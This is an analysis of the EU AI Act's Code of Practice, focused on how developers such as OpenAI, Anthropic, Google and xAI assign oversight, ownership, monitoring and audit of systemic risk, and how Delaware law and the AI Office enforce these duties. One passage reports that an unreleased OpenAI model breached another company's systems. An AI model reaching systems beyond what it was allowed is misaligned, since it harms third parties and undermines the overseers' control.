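Google and OpenAI are both groups of companies with several boards. The Code's duties fall on the signatory and the AI Act's on the provider. Until somebody settles which company in the group is the signatory or provider, it is unclear whose management body matters.

The Act does not treat a corporate group as a provider in its own right. Within one group, a British subsidiary might train a model, an American company own the brand, and an Irish company sign contracts with European customers.

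The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models include an example in which one actor has another develop a model, places it on the market itself, and is therefore the provider. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, but Google puts them on the market under its own name, so Google fits the role of provider better than Google DeepMind does. The Commission's public list of signatories also has "Google", without specifying a legal entity.

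This answer creates a problem for Google, because its main operating company, Google LLC, is a limited liability company, and Delaware law does not require such a company to have a board. Google LLC is owned by a holding company that belongs to Alphabet. The best-known board in the group, which has an audit committee of outside directors, is Alphabet's, two levels above Google LLC. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is in substance the executive in charge of the research, but he is not on Alphabet's board.

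Commitment 8 expressly lets a company use a body other than its own board, so it would be too strong to infer from the AI Act that a parent company's governance is irrelevant. That inference would rest on the Act's explicit mention of groups in other provisions, which suggests that a provider is otherwise a single company. For example, the AI Office supervises AI systems as well as models when the same provider, "or a group company", built both, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

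A corporate group gains little by placing a model in a small subsidiary to get the Code's lighter rules. The EU includes the staff of companies that control a firm, or that the firm controls, when deciding whether it is small or medium-sized. A lab with 200 employees therefore doesn't qualify as either if its parent has 100,000.

### Can a parent's committee oversee its subsidiary?

Under Measure 8.1, a signatory may give risk oversight to "one or multiple suitable independent bodies (such as councils or boards)" instead of a committee of its own board. The glossary does not define "suitable independent body", though it defines "independent external", the standard for outside evaluators, as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and being free from its control.

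A parent company's committee would probably fail that stricter test, since the parent's fortunes depend on the subsidiary, but the test should not apply here. Measure 8.1 refers to the supervisory part of the management body "or *another* suitable independent body", which implies that a company's own supervisory directors already count as independent. Those directors are not external to the company, so "independent" must mean something less strict, such as independence from the executives who create and manage the risk.

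A parent company's committee can meet this standard if its members do not run the subsidiary. Whether it is "suitable" depends on the information it receives and the powers it has. A committee that receives the subsidiary's test results and can delay a release is suitable, while a conglomerate's audit committee that spends most of its time on accounts and little on AI risk is much less so.

OpenAI has the clearest example of a suitable committee at a parent organization. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation held about 26% of the equity at the time, but it can appoint and remove the operating company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the operating company to take safety measures, including halting a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and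 California agreed not to oppose the restructuring on conditions that include these terms.

If OpenAI Group or one of its subsidiaries is the provider, this committee is not a committee of the provider's management body. It would still qualify as a suitable independent body, and probably a better one than the average board committee, because it has express power over releases. Its weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sat on the operating company's board when the new structure began. The conditions partly address this by requiring at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the operating company's board.

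### When the person overseen chooses the overseers

A committee of outside directors can still depend on the person it oversees. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairs its board. Because his shares carry ten votes each, he held about three fifths of the votes in 2025 with a much smaller share of the equity. He can elect or remove every director, including the outside directors who make up the audit and risk committee.

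Meta refused to sign the Code, according to *AI Act*, a guide to the Act by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, so Commitment 8 does not bind the company. Meta would probably meet the oversight condition if it did sign. The Code describes the alternative bodies as "independent", but it does not require a company to show that members of an ordinary board committee could keep their seats after disagreeing with the controlling shareholder. The AI Office could argue from the rule's purpose that a committee without this protection is not really supervising anybody, but the wording offers little support for that argument.

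Alphabet differs because its controlling founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are directors but neither is chief executive. Together they held just over half of the votes in 2025 and can remove Sundar Pichai, so the executives answer to somebody with real power. But Brin said in 2025 that he was working on Gemini almost every day. A controlling shareholder who contributes to the research and sits on the board that supervises it does not fit neatly into either function. The simplest solution is to keep him off the committee that oversees systemic risk, although its members would still depend on his and Page's votes for their board seats.

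Anthropic has tried to take the choice of directors away from people with a financial stake. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. But a large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

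Anthropic's directors are responsible for overseeing systemic risk unless the company assigns that responsibility elsewhere. The trust appoints directors but does not oversee the risk itself, and a trustee who reads about a failed safety test can do little until the next appointment. The trust does make directors less likely to lose their seats for delaying a profitable release.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is probably the hardest case. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX and has led both companies. A committee of the SpaceX board could oversee xAI from outside it, which sounds like independence, but the same man stands above the committee and the business that it oversees. The acquisition also affects who is bound. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter in 2025. If SpaceX now places Grok on the market under its own name, SpaceX is the provider,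 and it should confirm to the AI Office that it accepts its subsidiary's promise.

### What Delaware courts expect of directors and officers

Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI Group are all Delaware corporations, so their directors have oversight duties that exist independently of the Code. These duties began with *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of paying doctors for patient referrals, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for getting important information to them, but that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable.

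The Delaware Supreme Court later adopted this approach and said that directors breach the duty either by making no effort to set up a reporting system or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Both require bad faith, so a director who tries but does a poor job does not breach the duty.

For two decades shareholders nearly always lost such cases at an early stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) improved their chances. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received several warnings about the company's plants, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and said that managers' dealings with food inspectors were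 not enough.

A company that makes only AI models resembles Blue Bell in having a single line of business. If its directors have no committee for dangerous capabilities and never ask about them, shareholders have a decent argument against them after a disaster. The argument is weaker at Alphabet, which also sells advertising, cloud computing and much else, but it could still succeed. A company that follows Measure 8.1 would have much of what Blue Bell's board lacked, so directors have a personal interest in taking the measure seriously.

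*In re McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty from directors to officers. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed staff himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must gather information and report warning signs upward, ordinarily within their own area of responsibility. They might also have to report an especially serious warning outside that area.

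This decision matters for Commitment 8 because most of the people who own or monitor systemic risk are officers without board seats. An officer's duty depends on their area of responsibility, and a Framework that makes the head of research responsible for cyberattack risk is good evidence that her area includes it. After an attack, she would find it harder to argue that the warnings were somebody else's concern. Writing down who is responsible therefore has a legal effect in Delaware, possibly an unintended one.

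### What shareholders can enforce

Oversight duties protect the company, and through it the shareholders. If criminals use an AI model to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital cannot sue the developer's directors for poor oversight. Shareholders can sue, but usually only through a derivative suit, in which they bring the company's own claim and any money recovered goes to the company. They must first ask the board to sue or show why asking would be futile, for instance because most of the directors face a serious risk of liability.

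The McDonald's case later showed how much this matters. Five weeks after his ruling on officers, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings, even if imperfectly. Since those directors could decide impartially whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst, Laster also dismissed the shareholders' claim against Fairhurst, even though he had found that Fairhurst might have breached his duty as an officer.

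Delaware law poses a further obstacle for AI, because courts there apply oversight duties mainly to breaches of law and are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. After Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to enter the networks of the company's customers, shareholders sued the directors and showed that the full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity from its committees for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022 because, although the reporting was poor, the directors had not allowed the company to break the law and had not acted in bad faith.

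Before the AI Act, a developer's board that neglected systemic risk could have made much the same defence. Article 55(1) changes this by legally requiring companies that sell their models in the EU to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Passador (2025) argues that the Act will reshape corporate governance well beyond Europe by expanding the responsibilities of directors, compliance officers and in-house lawyers. Delaware's oversight duties are one plausible route, because a Delaware court can ask whether directors made a good-faith effort to see that the company obeyed the Act, even though the Act places no direct duties on directors in San Francisco.

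A breach of Commitment 8 alone would be weaker ground for a suit, since the Code is voluntary. Shareholders could cite the commitment as evidence that directors knew what a reasonable system looked like, but they could not ask a court to enforce it or to order the company to appoint a chief risk officer. Settlements can go further than judgments. The original Caremark settlement, for example, included a new board compliance committee.

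These rules also apply only to companies incorporated in Delaware. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and a 2025 Texas law lets public companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of the shares, for bringing a derivative suit. A wholly owned subsidiary's only shareholder is its parent, so Alphabet shareholders who wanted to sue over failures inside a subsidiary would have to rely on claims belonging to two or more companies.

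### Does a public benefit corporation owe the public more?

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. This protects directors who want to delay a release, because they can give some weight to the safety of people outside the company for its own sake. Directors of an ordinary corporation would need to explain how the delay serves shareholders in the long run.

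It does much less to force reluctant directors to act. The statute gives members of the public no claim against them. A balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be $10 billion of stock at a private company worth $500 billion. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so many more investors could sue if the company went public. Shareholders can still sue over a complete failure of oversight under the ordinary rules, without meeting the 2% threshold.

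OpenAI has accepted a stricter rule than the statute provides. Under its agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the operating company's directors must consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The foundation can replace directors who ignore this rule, and the attorney general can take action if the foundation does not.

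## How have AI developers allocated responsibility under the EU Code?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to show roughly what steps they follow to decide whether to release a model. But neither OpenAI's public summary for the EU nor Anthropic's voluntary safety policy sets out all four responsibilities in a way that clearly meets the conditions of Measure 8.1. In late 2025, the public frameworks of Google and xAI contained even less. Outsiders can often find out which body oversees systemic risk. They have much more trouble identifying an executive outside research and product development who monitors the risk, or an audit department that checks the work.

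### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page that the Commission keeps up to date, listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's obligations on transparency and copyright.

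The 21 companies have not necessarily all accepted Commitment 8. Apart from the note about xAI, the list does not show who signed which chapter. According to the European Commission, signing the Safety and Security chapter is optional for a company that neither develops a model with systemic risk nor intends to. This probably applies to several signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb. Commitment 8 matters mainly for a few companies with very capable models. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute site, the chairs who drafted the chapter give models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

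The list of signatories has shrunk since 1 August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 early signatories. All seven companies Euronews named are still on it, so the large developers have not left. The Commission does not explain the drop.

Meta is the most important company missing from the list of signatories. It announced before August 2025 that it would not sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing. Commitment 8 therefore does not apply to any of the three, although the AI Act itself can still apply to them.

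The AI Office also chairs a joint taskforce of signatories, which is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be well suited to settling open questions about Commitment 8, such as whether an executive without a board seat can own a risk.

### What the public documents assign

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compares eight developers with the Code's measures on responsibility. The Institute found no public safety framework for three of them (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). The comparison does not cover the signatories Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

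OpenAI and Anthropic have since published newer documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released on 28 May, is meant to be read with the company's older *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy on severe risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The entries for Google, xAI and Meta rely on the Institute's account of their 2025 frameworks. "Not identified" means the document, or the Institute's account of it, identifies no holder for the responsibility.

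| Developer | Document and date | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026; Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025 | Board of OpenAI Ireland "for EU purposes"; Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation | Not identified, though OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects recommendations on safeguards | Committee: Safety Advisory Group. Independence from research and product not identified | Legal and compliance reviews; outside security audits. Internal audit of systemic risk not identified |
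| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (voluntary), 8 July 2026 | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Roles: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Role: Responsible Scaling Officer. No rule that this person must be independent of research and product | Internal reviews; outside review of procedures about once a year. Audit department not identified |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 (councils from version 2.0) | Committees: "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Not identified | Committee: Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Independence not identified | Not identified |
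| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | Not identified | Roles: "risk owners" | Not identified | Not identified |
| Meta (has not signed) | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, 14 July 2025 | A leadership team, members unclear | Not identified, though the leadership team decides on releases | Not identified | Not identified |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Not covered by the Institute | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

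All the holders in the table are roles or groups, so none of these allocations names a person. Anthropic's policy describes the Responsible Scaling Officer only as "a designated member of staff". But AI Productivity, a technology news site, reported after the policy's 2024 revision that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, had taken the role. If someone has replaced him since, the policy did not need to change.

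### OpenAI's Irish board

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the published framework that California's frontier AI law requires. It is also OpenAI's public summary of the full Framework, which OpenAI must give the AI Office under the Code.

OpenAI's section on responsibility takes up less than a page. In it, OpenAI identifies OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and makes that company responsible for complying with the Code. Another company in the group, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with the Californian law. The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes".

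This answers which company in the OpenAI group is the provider, but it makes the Code's condition on risk ownership harder to meet. If the people who run OpenAI's research hold no post at the Irish company, then on a strict reading of the condition, nobody in that company's management could own the risk. If the AI Office instead interpreted the condition by its purpose, it could accept owners from elsewhere in the group, but OpenAI would still have to tell it who they are.

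The condition on oversight is easier to meet, though the Irish board may not be a good overseer. Because OpenAI has chosen a whole board instead of a committee, it would have to rely on the Code's alternative, a suitable independent body. The board could qualify if its members have no part in developing or selling the models. If they are OpenAI managers, they would be supervising their own superiors' decisions. The framework does not describe the board's membership, but Irish companies have to register their directors publicly.

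The Irish directors' one significant power is that their company, as the provider, could refuse to place a model on the EU market. Refusing would mean defying its parent, and the company could not make researchers in San Francisco train the model differently. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has much more power because it can halt a release altogether. OpenAI presents important changes to the framework to both bodies, but only the Irish board has the EU oversight role. Perhaps OpenAI's lawyers wanted the overseer to be within the legally responsible company.

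The framework doesn't identify a risk owner, an independent monitor or a head of internal audit. Some of the people who may propose changes to it could plausibly serve as the monitor: the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer and the General Counsel. The Chief Compliance Officer would probably suit the Code best, because compliance officers do not normally run research or product development. But permission to propose changes does not make any of these people responsible for monitoring a risk.

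For assurance, OpenAI mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether its risk management follows the framework. It also promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months and to correct any failure it finds to follow the Code. The legal department has a large part in this, as it oversees updates and considers the factors on which the assessment depends. Lawyers are a sensible choice for checking whether OpenAI has met a deadline, but they are less well placed to judge the quality of a test of cyberattack capability.

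OpenAI's outside auditors check its security controls, for instance whether an intruder could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company could pass these audits and still badly underestimate what criminals can do with the model through its ordinary interface.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (31 July 2026) explains how the company follows the Code. It describes OpenAI's model testing, its work with outside experts and its two frameworks, but does not mention who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk.

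### A release decision at OpenAI

For more detail on how it decides about releases, OpenAI refers readers of the EU summary to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*. The release of GPT-5 in 2025, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, shows how the process works:

1. OpenAI staff and outside testers evaluated the model, and OpenAI compiled the results into a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company, reviewed the evidence. It concluded that GPT-5-Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, had reached the "High" capability threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.
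3. OpenAI's Preparedness team described the safeguards in a Safeguards Report, and outside experts tried to break them.
4. The Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and may reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group, which knows most about the tests, can therefore object to a release but can't stop one. The Code allows this because it does not give monitors a veto. It is less clear whether the group is independent enough to count as a monitor. OpenAI describes it as "cross-functional", which could well mean that its members include leaders from research and product. They would be useful members because they understand the models, but none of them could be the separate executive that the monitoring condition requires.

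The Irish directors do not appear in these five steps. Their company is legally responsible for the model in the EU, but the public documents describe no specific point at which the directors review a release. In the EU summary, OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved" for continued development, without specifying who approves it.

This process may already be out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached another company's systems. OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The OECD page is an AI-generated summary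 of press reports, so it is weak evidence.

If the summary is right, the team that wrote GPT-5's Safeguards Report no longer exists, but the May 2026 framework still lets a "Head of Preparedness" propose changes. This illustrates a problem with assigning responsibility by job title.

### A release decision at Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance. When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it wrote that the framework would serve California's law "and other regulatory requirements", while the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain voluntary. The December announcement did not list harmful manipulation among the risks the framework covers, but Anthropic's Transparency Hub listed it by July 2026. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code always requires companies to assess. The compliance framework is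 therefore probably closer than the voluntary policy to what the AI Office receives.

The voluntary policy is still useful evidence of how Anthropic makes decisions. Anthropic has also described the Frameworks that the Code requires as building on it. Under the current version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, and the report goes through four steps:

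1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what this means for developing or deploying models.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

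The executives can't decide alone if a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from competitors' models, even though the overall danger from AI is high. Both the Board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report. The Trust can also demand an outside review of any Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. These powers give the trustees more influence over particular decisions than one would expect from their right to elect directors.

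In ordinary cases, though, the policy's timing requirement is now weaker. Under the 2025 version, decisions went to the Board and the Trust "before moving forward", in the words of the Future of Life Institute. Now the executives only have to inform both bodies promptly after approving the report. The directors might still hear in time to object, but the policy no longer guarantees it.

Another gap arises because Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model. If it published one in March and released a much more capable model in May, the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to approve relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic would have to publish a separate analysis of the new model's risks. But the policy expressly applies the four steps only to Risk Reports, not to these separate analyses. The directors might not receive a full Risk Report covering the May model until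 September, though regular briefings should keep the Trust informed in the meantime.

In 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not need a comprehensive assessment because it was not "notably more capable" than earlier models. Anthropic still ran automated tests and compared the model with its predecessors, and the Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the decision. The decision may have been right, but it shows that the officer can influence how much scrutiny a model gets as well as whether Anthropic releases it.

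The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties fall under two of the Code's roles, owning the risk and monitoring it. Approving releases is part of owning the risk, while overseeing compliance with the policy, receiving reports of violations and interpreting unclear rules are closer to monitoring. Someone with all these duties could still qualify as the monitor if they ran neither research nor product development. A chief science officer, as Kaplan also was in 2024, very likely could not. He could own the risk, but Anthropic would need a different executive to monitor it. It may have named one in the Framework it gave the AI Office.

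Anthropic limits the officer's power over complaints. Staff can report a possible violation to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and if the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be on the Board. The Board also gets quarterly updates on these complaints. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, which makes it harder to hide a bad test result from everyone who would understand it. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive it.

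Anthropic's public policy also goes further on assurance than OpenAI's summary. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. According to AI Productivity, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to follow procedure in the policy's first year by finishing some evaluations three days late. But the reviewer does not judge whether Anthropic assessed the risks correctly, so it could confirm that all four steps took place even if the release that followed was disastrous.

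Anthropic makes it easier than OpenAI does to tell who approved a release, because the decision belongs to two specific posts. OpenAI is clearer about what happens if the overseers disagree with a decision, because its committee can reverse it. Anthropic's directors can presumably overrule their chief executive too, as directors usually can, but the policy requires their approval only in the one exceptional case.

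### Google, xAI and Meta

Google relies on committees. Once a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the plan for dealing with it. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples of these bodies. The institute took these details from version 2.0 of the framework, which version 3.0 had already replaced.

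Google gives these councils only as examples, so a plan could go to one of them or to all three, and after a serious incident each could say that another had the final word. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how Google DeepMind carries out the framework, so it may review plans that it approved. A firm rule that, for example, the Trust & Compliance Council approves plans and the AGI Safety Council monitors would fit the Code better, as long as at least one senior person on the monitoring side did not run research.

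xAI comes closest to the Code's own vocabulary, because its framework provides for "risk owners" who must actively reduce the risks assigned to them. But the Institute found no body that monitors these owners, no overseer and no mention of audit. In the three lines model, that is a first line with nothing behind it.

The Institute also found no clear account of how xAI decides whether to release a model. xAI writes that the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark" (a standard test). That is reasonable for any single test, but it makes it more important to know who weighs the benefits against the risks. If the Framework that xAI gave the AI Office has the same gaps, xAI cannot rely on the presumption in Measure 8.1 and would struggle to show that it has met the general duty.

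At Meta, research and product teams review the results of risk assessments, with experts from several fields if necessary. A "leadership team" then approves the release, stops it or asks for more testing. The Institute couldn't establish who is on this team. Meta's framework still describes the release decision more clearly than xAI's, although xAI signed the chapter and Meta refused.

This does not show that signing makes no difference. Meta's framework is dated four days after the Commission published the Code, and xAI's less than six weeks after that, so neither company had much time to reorganise in response. To find out whether signing changes how companies allocate responsibility, one would have to compare their frameworks before and after, and include some companies that never signed.

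The frameworks also differ on risk culture, the subject of Measure 8.3. OpenAI lets employees see summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, subject to confidentiality limits, and has a policy for raising concerns. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting violations and restricts agreements that would stop staff from criticising its safety practices. The Institute found no internal reporting channel or protection against retaliation in Google's or Meta's framework. Large companies often put such rules in a separate policy for all employees, so their absence from the frameworks is weak evidence of how either company treats employees who raise concerns.

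### How much the outside comparisons prove

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' existing practices with a draft of the Code's safety and security measures. Such a comparison can show which measures have a precedent in the industry, but not whether companies changed anything after signing.

The Institute's comparison is more recent but also descriptive, with no scores. It sets extracts from each company's framework, with paraphrases and comments, beside a summary of the relevant measure. This makes gaps easy to spot, though the summaries omit some important details.

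The most important omission from the Institute's version is the rule that the monitor must not run research or product development. Without this rule, a company can appear to meet the monitoring condition even if its monitor also runs the research. The Institute also says that every signatory "will" meet the conditions for the presumption, such as having a head of internal audit, although these conditions are only a safe harbour.

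The Institute's comparison also overstates how much auditing the companies have done. Its audit entries for OpenAI and Anthropic mostly cover whether outsiders have tested security against theft and intrusion, which is only a small part of risk assurance under Measure 8.1. Without these security audits, the audit row would be nearly empty for all five companies.

### What a public summary can leave out

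The AI Office sees the full Framework, while the public may get only a summary. OpenAI's full version could have a section on responsibility like the one in METR's template, with the Chief Compliance Officer as monitor and an audit team under the Irish board. The absence of these details from the public summary therefore does not prove that OpenAI has broken its commitment.

OpenAI published who oversees systemic risk but not who owns, monitors or audits it. The omission is still weak evidence that OpenAI had not settled those roles when it published the summary, because a risk monitor's job title is seldom the kind of secret that the Code lets companies remove from a summary. The omission may also be innocent, since lawyers do not like to publish more promises than the rules require, especially ones that need updating whenever the company reorganises.

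A detailed public allocation can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the company follows it. Anthropic's policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant deployment decisions, but an outsider can't tell from the policy whether the officer has ever refused one. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for records of those decisions.

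## How can the EU check and enforce the duty?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand such records, and the Commission can fine a company that withholds them or supplies false ones. But the Commission can't fine a company for breaking Commitment 8 alone, because the Code is voluntary and the AI Act provides fines only for breaches of the Act. To penalise a company for allocating responsibility badly, the Commission would have to show that the company also breached Article 55. By December 2026, it had not publicly tried to show this in any case.

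The invented developer with 2,000 staff is a useful test case. It has signed the Safety and Security chapter. Its chief risk officer has resigned, the head of research has taken over safety, and it has no independent monitor. Nobody has yet used its models to cause harm.

### How the AI Office would find out

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it delegates this work to the AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. *Article 89*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, allows the AI Office to monitor compliance with the Act, including companies' "adherence to approved codes of practice". The AI Office may therefore check whether a signatory keeps Commitment 8, although it cannot fine the signatory for breaching it.

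The AI Office can see the problem at once if the company's updated Framework lists the head of research as the monitor, but it needs a tip if the Framework still gives only the old job title.

Employees are the most likely source of information. The AI Office now has an anonymous whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Any of the 40 people who worked for the departed chief risk officer could use it. Companies that build products on the model can also complain under Article 89(2), but they have to identify themselves and seldom know who does what inside the developer.

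Under Article 90, a scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a concrete risk from a particular model. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An unfilled post in a developer's organisation chart would probably not be enough to justify an alert.

### Asking who monitors the risk

The first formal step is an information request. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documents that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

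In the invented case, the AI Office could ask who monitors systemic risk, what else that person runs, and when that person last objected to a release. It could probably also ask for the person's name, which is arguably necessary for assessing compliance because the post could be vacant. The AI Office can therefore use an information request to get the names that the Code lets companies leave out of their Frameworks, but it has to ask for them.

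The people legally authorised to represent the company must supply the answer. They can use lawyers, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is wrong.

If the company relied on an old organisation chart and replied that an independent chief risk officer monitors the risk, the Commission could fine it under Article 101(1)(b) for negligently supplying incorrect information. The Commission would not have to prove that the company had breached Article 55 or that its models were dangerous. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking the substantive rules. Elsewhere in the Act, the limit for misleading the authorities is only 1% or €7.5 million, according to the National Law Review.

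If the company admits that the head of research monitors her own work, it can't be fined for the answer because it is correct, but the admission gives the Commission its best evidence against the company.

### Testing the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* text allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can do this if the answers to an information request are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel.

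The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for these evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request at least as much access as the provider's employees have to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluators. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with any provider during the previous 12 months.

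Model evaluations are of little use for finding out who monitors whom. Evaluators could discover that the model can competently help someone attack a power grid, but its answers would not reveal that the head of research had approved her own tests. An evaluation is more useful if it uncovers a serious danger that the company's assessment missed, because the lack of a monitor is then a plausible reason for the mistake.

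Article 92(7) suits the problem better. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue about internal testing, safeguards, and "other internal procedures and measures" against systemic risk. Those procedures surely include having someone outside research check the research team's work.

### Requesting a new monitor

One would expect the Commission to be able to tell the company to appoint an independent monitor. The European Commission's *Article 93* text makes this surprisingly difficult. It allows the Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to request three kinds of measure:

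- appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

Articles 53 and 54 cover technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, is not on the list. The Commission would therefore have to evaluate the model, find a serious concern, and then argue that appointing a monitor is a mitigation measure. It could make that argument fairly easily if it found a danger the company had missed. If the model turned out to be safe, the Commission could not request the appointment under the second heading.

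A recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page is broader, saying that compliance with providers' obligations should be enforceable through requests for appropriate measures, with no exception for Article 55. But a recital cannot add an article to a list that omits it. Withdrawing the model has no such precondition in the text, though it would be far out of proportion to a vacancy. Article 94 also gives the company procedural rights taken from the EU's market surveillance regulation.

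An agreed solution is more promising. If the company offers commitments during the structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding under Article 93(3) and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The company could offer to hire a chief risk officer who does not run research. Its promise under the Code would then become a legal obligation for that company alone. It is still just as debatable whether an appointment counts as a mitigation measure, but a company that proposed the appointment is unlikely to object. Most companies would probably agree, since one executive's salary costs much less than a long dispute with the Commission. If the company later broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

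The implementing regulation also provides for interim measures, which can keep a model off the market. These require an urgent risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* breach of the Act. Article 93 gives the Commission no simple corrective order for a breach of this duty. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, which may well be right for most other breaches.

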